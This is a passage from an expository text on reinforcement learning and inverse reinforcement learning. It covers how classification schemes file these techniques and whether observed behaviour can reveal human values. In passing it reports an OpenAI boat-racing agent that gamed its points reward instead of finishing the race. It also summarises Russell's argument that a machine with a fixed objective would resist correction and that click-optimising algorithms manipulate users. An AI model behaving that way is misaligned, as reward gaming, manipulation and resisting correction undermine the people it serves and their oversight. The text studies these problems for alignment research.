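| Separate adjustment for every road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the separate adjustments, some of which correct the map rather than describe drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave that segment a large positive reward to cancel the penalty. This improved the recommended route, but the reward doesn't reflect a preference for that segment. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some of their routes were presumably ones that Google had recommended.

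## Where classifications of AI techniques put each of them

Google's route model would be hard to file under one heading. It represents the road network as an MDP, a neural network supplies part of the rewards, IRL fitted those rewards to drivers' trips, and a planning program uses them to find routes. People who index papers or patents reach different answers on whether work like this belongs to one category of AI technique or several, mostly because they sort by different criteria.

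### What the techniques share

The best argument for a single category is the Bellman equation. If the tired worker works for one day and then goes back to her best policy, the equation gives

59.86 = 4 + 0.9 × 62.07.

Planning, Q-learning and IRL all use this equation but differ in which parts of it are known. The number on the left is the Q-value of working when tired, 4 is her pay for it, and 62.07 is the value of being tired the next day. A planner is given the pay and the transition probabilities and calculates the other two numbers. Q-learning, with a table or a network, moves an estimate of the left-hand side towards a sampled right-hand side. An observer using IRL sees how often she works when tired, which is evidence about the left-hand side, and tries to infer the 4.

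The techniques also build on one another. Most IRL algorithms solve a planning or RL problem in every round, so a faster planner makes IRL faster. RL and IRL are also both defined in terms of MDPs. Van Otterlo and Wiering present the MDP as a formal framework, with RL and dynamic programming (the family that includes value iteration and policy iteration) as two classes of algorithms for it. Ng and Russell define IRL as a problem "in Markov decision processes".

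But a category built on the MDP would include work that few people would call AI, such as Howard's catalogue policy for Sears and the economists' study of Danish car owners. It would also exclude some work that nearly everyone calls RL. When several agents learn at once, the problem is a stochastic game rather than an MDP, yet researchers call the subject multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### A model, two problems, an algorithm and an approximator

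The case against a single category is that its members are different kinds of things. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a paper on adversarial IRL, calls RL a "paradigm", Q-learning an "algorithm" and IRL a "field", and describes MDPs as a way to model RL problems formally. An MDP isn't really a technique, because it defines a problem and can't itself be run.

| Name | Kind of thing | What is known at the start | What comes out |
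|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Mathematical model | – | – |
| Value iteration | Planning algorithm | Transition probabilities and rewards | A policy |
| RL | Problem, and the methods for it | Experienced states, actions and rewards | A policy |
| Q-learning | One RL algorithm | The same | Q-values, and from them a policy |
| Deep RL | RL with a neural network as approximator | The same | A policy |
| IRL | Inference problem, and the methods for it | Behaviour, and usually the transition probabilities | A reward function |

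Sources even differ on whether RL and IRL are problems or methods. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, define RL as the problem an agent faces when it learns by trial and error. Van Otterlo and Wiering call it a class of algorithms, and Arora and Doshi accept both readings for IRL.

A classification that strictly separated models, algorithms and problems would put MDPs with other mathematical models, such as queues and Bayesian networks, and Q-learning with algorithms. RL and IRL might both go under problems. Deep RL has no obvious place, because its name combines a problem with a way of representing the answer.

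Classifying techniques by the information available to the learner divides the group differently. Textbooks usually divide machine learning into supervised learning, unsupervised learning and RL. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, calls them three types of experience. Value iteration does not fit this scheme because it does not learn from experience. IRL is closer to supervised learning because its data consist of a demonstrator's actions, without rewards.

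Classifying techniques by their output would separate IRL, which produces a reward function, from everything that produces a policy, and would put behavioural cloning with RL. Classifying them by how the answer is represented would put DQN with image recognition under neural networks and tabular Q-learning elsewhere, although both use the same update. Only classifying by the underlying mathematical model keeps the whole group together, and that would also include the catalogues and the Danish cars.

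### How ACM indexes research papers

The Computing Classification System of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a standard index of computing subjects, and ACM requires authors to choose entries from it for their papers. ACM (2012) describes the current version as a "poly-hierarchical ontology". Dublin Core's *ACM Computing Classification System* explains that one concept can appear under several parents, whereas the previous version, from 1998, was a strict tree.

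According to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, a contractor wrote first drafts of the new version from the search logs of ACM's digital library, a machine analysis of its texts and keywords, and older taxonomies. A group of 120 specialists under Zvi Kedem of New York University then revised the drafts over a year. Since people search for models, problems and algorithms alike, a classification drawn from these sources is unlikely to have entries that are all the same kind of thing.

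At its second level the scheme lists "Artificial intelligence" and "Machine learning" side by side, although most people regard machine learning as a part of AI. The techniques are nearly all on the machine-learning side, but on three separate branches:

- "Learning paradigms" contains RL, and RL contains IRL and apprenticeship learning.
- "Machine learning approaches" contains MDPs, partially observable MDPs and stochastic games, next to neural networks and kernel methods.
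- "Machine learning algorithms" contains dynamic programming methods, and these contain Q-learning, value iteration, policy iteration and temporal-difference learning.

IRL is directly beneath RL, but Q-learning, the best-known RL algorithm, is not. The nearest heading that covers both Q-learning and RL is machine learning as a whole. Grouping Q-learning with value iteration makes some sense, because Q-learning approximates value iteration one sample at a time and a reader interested in the mathematics would want them together, but this also means that value iteration counts as a machine-learning algorithm even though it learns nothing from data. Deep RL has no entry of its own, so authors have to combine the entries for RL and neural networks.

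RL appears a second time under "Theory of computation", beside MDPs in the list of topics in machine-learning theory. Elsewhere in the scheme, the two sit on different branches. The same work could also fit other entries, such as planning under uncertainty on the AI side or operations research under "Applied computing", which would best suit Howard's work on catalogues.

The 1998 version was much coarser. Under artificial intelligence, ACM (1998) had one code for learning (I.2.6) and another for "Problem Solving, Control Methods, and Search" (I.2.8), but none for RL or MDPs. Dynamic programming was an uncoded descriptor under I.2.8, while Markov processes belonged to probability and statistics, in a different top-level category. The three-way split predates the current branches, since a paper on Q-learning would most naturally have gone under learning, one on value iteration under problem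 solving, and one on the theory of MDPs under mathematics.

Some researchers doubt that committees should draw up such schemes. *Multi-view of the ACM classification system* (2012), which examined how authors had used ACM's terms over ten years, calls traditional schemes of this sort "static and sketchy". The Open University hosts an alternative, the Computer Science Ontology, which a program called Klink-2 generates from publications. It has hundreds of subtopics for some research areas, and its maintainers can keep it current by running the program on new papers. It probably still mixes different kinds of category, because the program learns from how authors write, and authors use "reinforcement learning" for a problem, a set of methods and a field.

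### RL as a branch of neural networks

Patent offices need a classification for a more practical reason, which is to find earlier inventions that might make a new application invalid. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, maintains the International Patent Classification. Most AI techniques fall in its class G06N, which WIPO's *Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* sets out in full. RL has the code G06N 3/092, and the headings above it are, from the top:

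1. computing arrangements based on biological models (3/00);
2. neural networks (3/02);
3. learning methods (3/08);
4. reinforcement learning (3/092).

Each heading in the patent classification narrows the one above it, so 3/092 covers RL as a way of training neural networks. This describes deep RL well, but not the worker's table of four Q-values or anything else in RL before researchers began to use networks. The top heading happens to suit RL, since the idea of reinforcement came from experiments on animals, but the classification places RL there because of neural networks, not animal learning.

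There is no entry for MDPs, Q-learning or IRL. An examiner classifying a patent on an MDP planner might consider 7/00, for specific mathematical models. The closest entry there is 7/01, for probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. That description would cover an MDP's transition probabilities but not its actions or rewards. For Q-learning with a table, the closest match is machine learning in general (20/00), whose only subdivisions are kernel methods and ensemble learning. An application on adversarial IRL could receive codes for RL, adversarial learning and generative networks, but a searcher couldn't tell from them that the invention infers rewards.

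The entries for RL, supervised learning and unsupervised learning date only from January 2023, and all three are under neural networks. Machine learning in general has had its own group only since 2019. The entries were evidently added late, after learning had come to mean training a neural network in industry, so their placement is understandable. Still, the scheme classifies these techniques first by the approximator they use and only then by the problem they solve.

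WIPO's 2019 report on trends in AI patents classifies the same techniques differently. Its list of AI techniques puts RL under machine learning, at the same level as neural networks and deep learning. WIPO's searches for the report combined patent codes with key phrases because the codes alone would have missed too much.

### Textbooks, conferences and the EU's definition

Teachers sort these topics by what a student needs to know first. *Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, 2023), a set of lecture slides for a machine-learning course at MIT, covers value iteration under MDPs and then starts a new part for RL and Q-learning. The reading list gives three "flavors" of the same material: Sutton and Barto for RL, Dimitri Bertsekas for control and optimisation, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for planning and AI.

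Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the most widely used textbook on the subject, divides the group by what the agent knows. It covers MDPs, value iteration and policy iteration in the part on uncertain knowledge and reasoning. A later part, on machine learning, has a chapter on RL that covers Q-learning, deep RL and IRL. Of the schemes here, this one comes closest to the distinction between planning and learning. It has the advantage of placing Q-learning under RL, but the drawback of separating MDPs from the methods that learn in them.

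Conferences have to send each paper to reviewers who understand it, so their categories tend to follow communities of researchers. In recent years AAAI, one of the largest general AI conferences, has offered a keyword for planning with Markov models under planning, and keywords for RL and for imitation learning with IRL under machine learning. An author's choice between them can be close to arbitrary.

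*Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014), a paper at the large machine-learning conference ICML, shows why. It presents a method for finding policies that do well even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. If the chance that a day's work tires the worker could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, a robust planner uses the worst case, 60 per cent, and puts the value of being rested at 64.94 instead of 68.97. Dynamic programming can solve small problems of this kind. For large ones, Tamar and colleagues use what they describe as an RL approach to a planning problem, and their method is a form of approximate dynamic programming. ICML listed the paper under Markov decision processes, but RL, planning or dynamic programming would also have been correct.

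The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems", and in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what that term covers. The guidelines list RL as an approach to machine learning, alongside supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning, and describe it as learning from a system's own experience using a reward function. They exclude some programs for traditional mathematical optimisation, and also classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions without having learned from data. The Act doesn't cover MDPs as such, because it regulates systems and an MDP is a description of a problem.

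### Hard cases

| Case | ACM's 2012 scheme | Patent classification | AI system under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Q-learning, under dynamic programming methods | Machine learning (20/00) | Yes |
| Value iteration | Value iteration, under dynamic programming methods | Mathematical models (7/00), if anywhere | Unclear |
| AlphaZero | RL, neural networks and game tree search | RL (3/092) and dynamic search (5/01) | Yes |
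| Behavioural cloning with a network | Supervised learning, or learning from demonstrations | Supervised learning (3/09) | Yes |
| Training on human comparisons | RL, with no exact entry for the comparisons | Supervised learning (3/09) and RL (3/092) | Yes |

These are the closest entries, and an examiner or author could defend others.

The patent scheme fails most clearly on Q-learning with a table, because replacing the table with a neural network changes the classification code even though the learning rule stays the same.

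**Value iteration** is the hardest of these techniques to classify under the EU guidelines. The guidelines include "search and optimisation methods" among the approaches that work from knowledge encoded by people, which suggests that value iteration counts as AI. But Bellman's method from the 1950s is also a good example of traditional optimisation, so it may be excluded.

Suppose a company sells software that contains only the worker's best policy, "work when rested, rest when tired". Value iteration, Q-learning or a manager's common sense could have produced that rule. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that follow rules defined solely by people, so the manager's version is presumably not an AI system, while the Q-learning version is much more likely to count as one, even though the two programs do exactly the same thing. Any scheme that sorts policies by how they were produced will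 classify some identical programs differently, which may be reasonable for a library but is awkward for a law about what products do.

AlphaZero is fairly easy to classify because both indexes allow several entries for one piece of work. Its opponent in the 2017 match, Stockfish, searched ahead and scored positions with a formula that programmers had designed. That version was close to the kind of chess program that the guidelines exclude, although the developers had tuned the formula on test games. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, which places it among the programs that the guidelines include.

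Sources differ on whether "imitation learning" covers IRL as well as **behavioural cloning**. Lecture notes from Stanford University define it as learning to imitate an expert's policy, either directly, by cloning, or indirectly, by inferring the expert's reward, which is IRL. *Operational Research* uses the term only for the direct approach and treats IRL as the alternative. A search for "imitation learning" would therefore include or exclude IRL depending on which definition the indexer used.

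The Stanford notes also cover DAgger (dataset aggregation), which is harder to classify than cloning. It addresses the clone's tendency to drift into states that the demonstrator never visited. The clone acts for a while, the expert says what she would have done in each state it reached, and her answers join the training data for the next round. Every example comes with a correct answer, as in supervised learning, and there is no reward. But the learner's own behaviour determines which examples it gets, which is characteristic of RL.

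**Training on human comparisons** uses supervised learning for the reward model, then RL for the language model. One could also call the first step IRL, since it infers a reward from what people did. Whether choosing between two answers counts as the kind of behaviour IRL learns from is partly a matter of definition, and the existing entries contain no guidance on it.

### What misfiling costs

Wrong entries do harm mainly when people use them to search for papers or count them. They do little harm to a reader who finds the paper anyway. ACM's digital library uses the entries to find similar documents, build profiles of authors' expertise and identify institutions' strong research areas. If a university's MDP researchers always choose the MDP entry, the university may appear to do little RL.

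Having multiple entries for these techniques makes papers easier to find but harder to count. Suppose 100 papers use the techniques. Seventy are listed under RL and 35 under MDPs, including 15 listed under both, and ten are listed under neither. Counting only the RL entry finds 70 papers. Adding the two entries gives 105, because 15 papers are counted twice. Removing the duplicates gives 90, which still leaves out the ten papers listed under neither entry.

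The place of publication is no better as a guide. The University of Cape Town files a 2023 paper by Toledo, Buys and Shock under RL in its computer science repository, but the paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference. It is about agents that learn to act in text-based environments. Counting RL research by conference would miss it, and counting language research by ACM entry might too.

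Comparisons over time are riskier still. When ACM introduced the 2012 scheme, it mapped the old codes to the new ones, but the mapping could not add detail that the old codes lacked. A paper with only the 1998 code for learning might be about Q-learning or decision trees. A chart of papers with the Q-learning entry could therefore show a sharp rise after 2012 simply because the index changed. Counts under the patent code for RL could rise around 2023 for the same reason, to the extent that offices have not reclassified older patents.

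A patent examiner who receives an application on scheduling lifts with a table of Q-values, and searches only 3/092, could miss earlier patents on the same method because they don't involve neural networks. The office might then grant a patent for something that isn't new, and a competitor would have to challenge it in court. Examiners know this and also search by text.

Text searches also miss relevant papers, because different fields have used different names for these techniques. Control theorists published RL methods as "neuro-dynamic programming" and "approximate dynamic programming". Work on inferring rewards appeared as "inverse optimal control" and, in economics, as "dynamic discrete choice". A search for "inverse reinforcement learning" finds papers under these names only if they also mention that term. Searches can return irrelevant papers too, since immunologists abbreviate muramyl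 dipeptide, a fragment of bacterial cell walls, as MDP.

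## The argument that behaviour can reveal human values

Much of IRL's appeal comes from the hope that a machine that can infer a reward function from behaviour might also learn what people value by observing what they do. The obvious alternative is to write those values down as a reward function, but writing reward functions by hand has gone wrong even in simple games.

### Why not write the reward by hand

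In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an RL agent that the company had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there without finishing the race, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

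The learning algorithm worked as intended, but the reward was flawed. It had been a good enough substitute for winning when the players were people who wanted to win.

Most everyday tasks don't come with a score. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) mention how hard it is to assign a number to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Leaving such things out of a reward function gives them a weight of zero, so a cleaning robot with no reward for intact vases will break one whenever that saves a step.

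Behaviour can reflect concerns that nobody would think to list. An article about learning preferences on the robotics website Robohub points out that even the state of a room is evidence of what its occupant wants. If someone has lived there for years and a vase is still intact, she has probably taken care to walk around it. Dust on the vase is weak evidence of what she wants, because dust settles without any effort on her part.

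### Russell's case for inferring values

When Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, he suggested, according to Arora and Doshi, that it could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He was more ambitious in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he made learning from behaviour part of a proposal for how to build AI.

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarises the proposal. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. He considers this unworkable outside artificial settings such as chess, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective would also have a reason to resist correction. His main example is social media. He argues that algorithms rewarded for clicks learn to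 manipulate users into clicking more predictably, and that this may contribute to political extremism. He asserts this effect without measuring it.

Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more, because it then has a reason to observe people before doing anything drastic. Otherwise, it may as well act on the average of all the objectives it considers possible.

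### Revealed preference

The idea that choices show what people want is older than IRL. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory later called revealed preference. If a worker takes job A when she could have had job B, she reveals a preference for A. If she later takes B while A is still available, either she was indifferent, her tastes have changed or one of the choices was a mistake. As long as her choices never conflict, an economist can rank the options and assign higher numbers, called utilities, to those she prefers.

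A ranking of the worker's preferences doesn't show how strong they are. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can. Suppose her favourite job has a utility of 1 and her least favourite has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between keeping her present job and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the favourite and a 30 per cent chance of the least favourite, her present job has a utility of 0.7.

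*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) places IRL in this tradition. IRL uses sequences of choices instead of single choices, and a sum of rewards over time instead of a utility for each outcome. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of training language models on people's preferences to the same theory.

Economists have long disagreed about whether a utility function measures how well off a person is or merely summarises her choices. The answer isn't needed to predict what she will buy, but it matters a great deal when designing a machine to act on her behalf.

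### The argument in four premises

The argument for learning human values through IRL needs four premises:

1. What a person values can be expressed as a reward function.
2. If people chose optimally, their behaviour would fix that function closely enough.
3. Their departures from optimal choice can be modelled well enough.
4. A system that acts on the inferred function serves the person.

Russell's purpose in 1998 was to model behaviour, which does not require premise 4. The example of the worker has already shown why premise 2 is doubtful, since resting when tired is optimal for her as long as tired work pays no more than about 6.2. Premise 3 requires the observer to tell her mistakes from choices she makes for hidden reasons. But if premise 1 is false, the observer has no function to find, however good the data.

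### The reward hypothesis

RL researchers have a name for a claim very close to premise 1. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that having a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

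- **Completeness:** of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
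- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility for every complete history, and the reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises that utility. But this reward would depend on everything that had happened before, so the agent would need to remember its whole past. The fifth condition removes this dependence. If t is the first step of a history and h is the rest, then

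u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The first step adds its own reward and may make later events count for less, but it can never reverse the order of two possible continuations. (The factor γ(t) is a discount factor that can differ from step to step, which is more general than the single γ of a standard MDP.)

Psychology experiments show that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This is a reasonable defence of premise 1, but the violations remain a problem for premise 3. A better test of premise 1 is whether some values violate the conditions even when nobody makes a mistake.

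### Promises and equal treatment

Suppose a shopkeeper has two regular customers who take turns asking for credit. She thinks it equally acceptable to give credit to both or to neither, but wrong to treat them differently. No reward that depends only on the current customer and her decision can express this. Under such a reward, if giving credit to both and giving it to neither are both optimal policies, then giving and refusing credit must both be optimal for each customer, so giving credit to one and refusing the other is optimal too.

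This has the same structure as an example from Abel and colleagues, who prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, meaning one that ignores everything before the present step. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. These tasks break the fifth condition because an earlier step reverses the ranking of the options that follow. Giving credit to the second customer is better than refusing it if the first customer received credit, and worse if he didn't.

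We can fix this by enlarging the state, as with the worker's bonus for every third day. If the state records what the shopkeeper did last time, a reward for doing the same again expresses her value exactly. The worker's state can likewise include the promise to a colleague to come in on Friday.

An agent that is sensitive to risk may also need a larger state. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it has just received gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 from the average total for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if its state includes the first reward.

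So values about how a thing is done, or in what order, don't refute premise 1, but they make it less useful to an observer. Recording whether the worker has made each of ten possible promises turns her two states into 2,048. The observer also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter to the worker. If the observer's states leave out promises, no algorithm can find a reward for keeping them, and her coming in tired on Friday will look like a mistake or a liking for work.

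Abel and colleagues also measured how often such failures occur in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and failures became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. The experiment shows that failures are easy to find, but because the sets were random, it does not show how many human values are affected.

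### Limits and absolute rules

Some values limit one thing while allowing a person to pursue another. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest possible takings with no more than one accident a year on average. Plan A brings in 5 with one accident a year, and plan B brings in 10 with two. Plan C, keeping the taxis in the garage, brings in nothing and causes no accidents. The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But suppose a coin toss decides between C and one of the other plans. Combined with C, plan B averages 5 with one accident, which is within the limit, while plan A averages only 2.5. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal breaks the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that MDPs with such constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

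The firm is arguably confused, since a coin toss doesn't make plan B any safer. An absolute rule is harder to dismiss as confusion. Suppose a salesman won't accept any risk of telling a lie in exchange for more pay. Continuity requires that some risk be small enough to accept, so his values violate it. Giving an agent a large penalty for lying doesn't reproduce his rule. If the penalty is 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand risk of lying lowers the expected reward by only 1, so the agent will accept that risk for a reward of 2.

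A large enough penalty solves the problem in any one finite MDP, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. But a penalty large enough for one job may be too small for another with higher pay or smaller risks. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. This weakens one of the main arguments for IRL, that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does.

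### Values without a common scale

The completeness condition causes the deepest disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. The options are not equally good either, because then a slightly higher income in one country should settle the matter, and it may not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments indicating that some people do have such gaps in their preferences.

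Premise 1 has a good defence. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under conditions much like the others, a utility function can agree with all of a person's actual preferences and arbitrarily rank the options she has not ranked. A machine that maximised such a function would never choose something she thinks worse than another available option. But it would settle the hard choices for her, which may be the ones she most wants to make herself.

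Gaps in a person's preferences also mislead an observer. Suppose a nurse can work an extra shift at a hospice or at a better-paid private clinic, and takes each half the time because she can't rank them. A Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1 infers that the two shifts have the same Q-value, and predicts that a bonus worth 2 at the clinic would make her choose it 88 per cent of the time. If she still takes each half the time, the observer may conclude that she chooses carelessly, rather than that she can't rank the shifts. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues more generally that preference data can't reveal people's values where they have no preference.

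One alternative is to use a separate reward for each value and leave some of the trade-offs between values unspecified. This gives up the single number in premise 1 but keeps most of the mathematics of MDPs.

### Whether preferences are values

The test of premise 1 so far depends on the assumption that a person's values consist of preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. A smoker who wants to quit may be disposed to smoke and enjoy it while judging that she shouldn't, but IRL observes only what she does.

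They also call preference a "thin" concept, because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick", because they describe a thing as well as judging it. People form preferences by applying these concepts to the options in front of them, so their preferences come from their values and reasons.

The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose two workers both rest when tired, one to protect her health and the other because she makes mistakes that hurt customers. The same reward function fits both. If the employer then installs a system that catches every mistake, the second worker no longer has a reason to rest, but the first still does. An observer who knows only the rewards for "rested" and "tired" can't predict which worker will stop resting.

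One could reply by defining the reward over better features, such as the worker's health and harm to customers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a promising start. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve, and judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what others have published. A weighted sum of such features also assumes that the values always have a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose a model in which a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. The complexity of the concepts is not a decisive objection to reward functions, because a neural network could in principle compute a feature as complicated as helpfulness. The lack of a common scale is a more serious objection, as is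 their doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to recover the concepts.

Russell could also reply that honesty and health are already part of people's preferences. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of his book, notes that he uses "preferences" in the economist's sense. These preferences are over whole possible futures and include anything a person cares about. This makes premise 1 easier to accept but premise 2 harder, because nobody ever chooses between whole futures, and the more a utility function is allowed to depend on, the less any behaviour reveals about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, but a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour just as well.

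Some philosophers identify a person's good with what she would prefer if she were well informed. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends this view against its main critics, though without AI in mind. The view could explain why satisfying the smoker's craving doesn't serve her. But it also makes her behaviour at best indirect evidence of her good, since she might have acted differently with better information.

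Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that these norms can also be incommensurable, and expects preference-based methods to remain important because behavioural data are abundant. Both points seem right, but neither shows that preferences are the same as values.

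People often seem to choose between chatbot answers for reasons other than their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations about values or controversial subjects in which users had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, and general quality mattered more. The true share could be higher, because people may act on values without mentioning them and because a language model classified the explanations. But an observer who treated every choice as a statement of values would evidently be wrong much of the time.

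Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system learning them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI, so their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A reward function can allow for change if the state includes enough of the person's history, but including that history doesn't settle whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

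### Learning several values at once

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to infer values explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in a single reward. They start from a list of named values. A "grounding" defines each value by scoring how well any course of action promotes it, and an agent's "value system" is its overall ranking of courses of action.

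In their introductory example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The scores are negative because they represent costs:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, yet prefers the motorway because it saves so much fuel. She would choose the city centre only if the ratio of the weights were above 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The weights have meaning only relative to the units of the scores. If the same fuel consumption had scores twice as large, a sustainability weight of ½ would express the same value system.

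The method first learns the grounding from pairs of trajectories, each with a number for how much better one promotes a given value than the other. For two trajectories with scores A and B, this number is e^A/(e^A + e^B), which is 0.57 for the city centre on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The method then uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer each agent's weights from its behaviour. It assumes that scores add up over the steps of a trajectory, that agents combine values in a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that they consider anything else only to break ties. It also assumes that everyone in a society understands the values in roughly the same way.

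The first experiment simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise, with 1,200 states and two values. "Professionalism" favoured good practice, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, and "proximity" favoured saving lives even at great risk. After training on 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned grounding ranked at least 98 per cent of new pairs of trajectories correctly. IRL then recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002.

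The second experiment used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, 7,000 comparisons for each value, and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the learned grounding was almost perfect, and the inferred weights reproduced the agents' choice of routes exactly, apart from ties. But the weights themselves were sometimes wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
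|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

These experiments test the algorithms but not premise 1. The agents were simulations whose values were weighted sums by design, and the IRL stage had access to their complete policies, not just a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a similar method on real data, but only for one-off choices.

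The errors in the weights arose because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so an agent that cares only about time and comfort behaves much like one that also cares about fuel. The first agent in the table gave sustainability no weight, but the algorithm inferred a weight of about 15 per cent. In a city where saving fuel meant taking longer, a navigation system using the inferred weights could send that agent on slower routes to save fuel, which it doesn't value.

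## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Premise 2 of the argument for learning values through IRL is that if people chose optimally, their behaviour would determine their reward function closely enough. A fair test of this premise assumes that the observer has unlimited data, knows the transition probabilities, and watches a demonstrator who makes no mistakes or makes them in a known way. Any remaining doubt concerns identifiability, the extent to which the available behaviour determines the reward function. The premise is usually false when the observer sees only one environment, because very different reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. Observing several environments can make it true, but the conditions required are easier to arrange in a simulator than in a person's life.

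### Where the ambiguity comes from

The simplest alternative to the true reward is a constant, such as zero everywhere, which fits anything an optimal demonstrator does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another that is nearly as uninformative, which gives a positive reward for whichever action the demonstrator takes in each state and nothing for the others. This would reward the worker for working when rested and resting when tired, without explaining why she prefers either.

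The worker's behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of her rewards. Doubling them all doubles every Q-value, and adding 1 to each raises every Q-value by 10. Neither change affects which action is best, even for an agent acting for her in a new job. But the scale matters if someone has to add her reward to another person's, because an observer who can't tell whether a reward is 4 or 8 doesn't know how much weight to give her.

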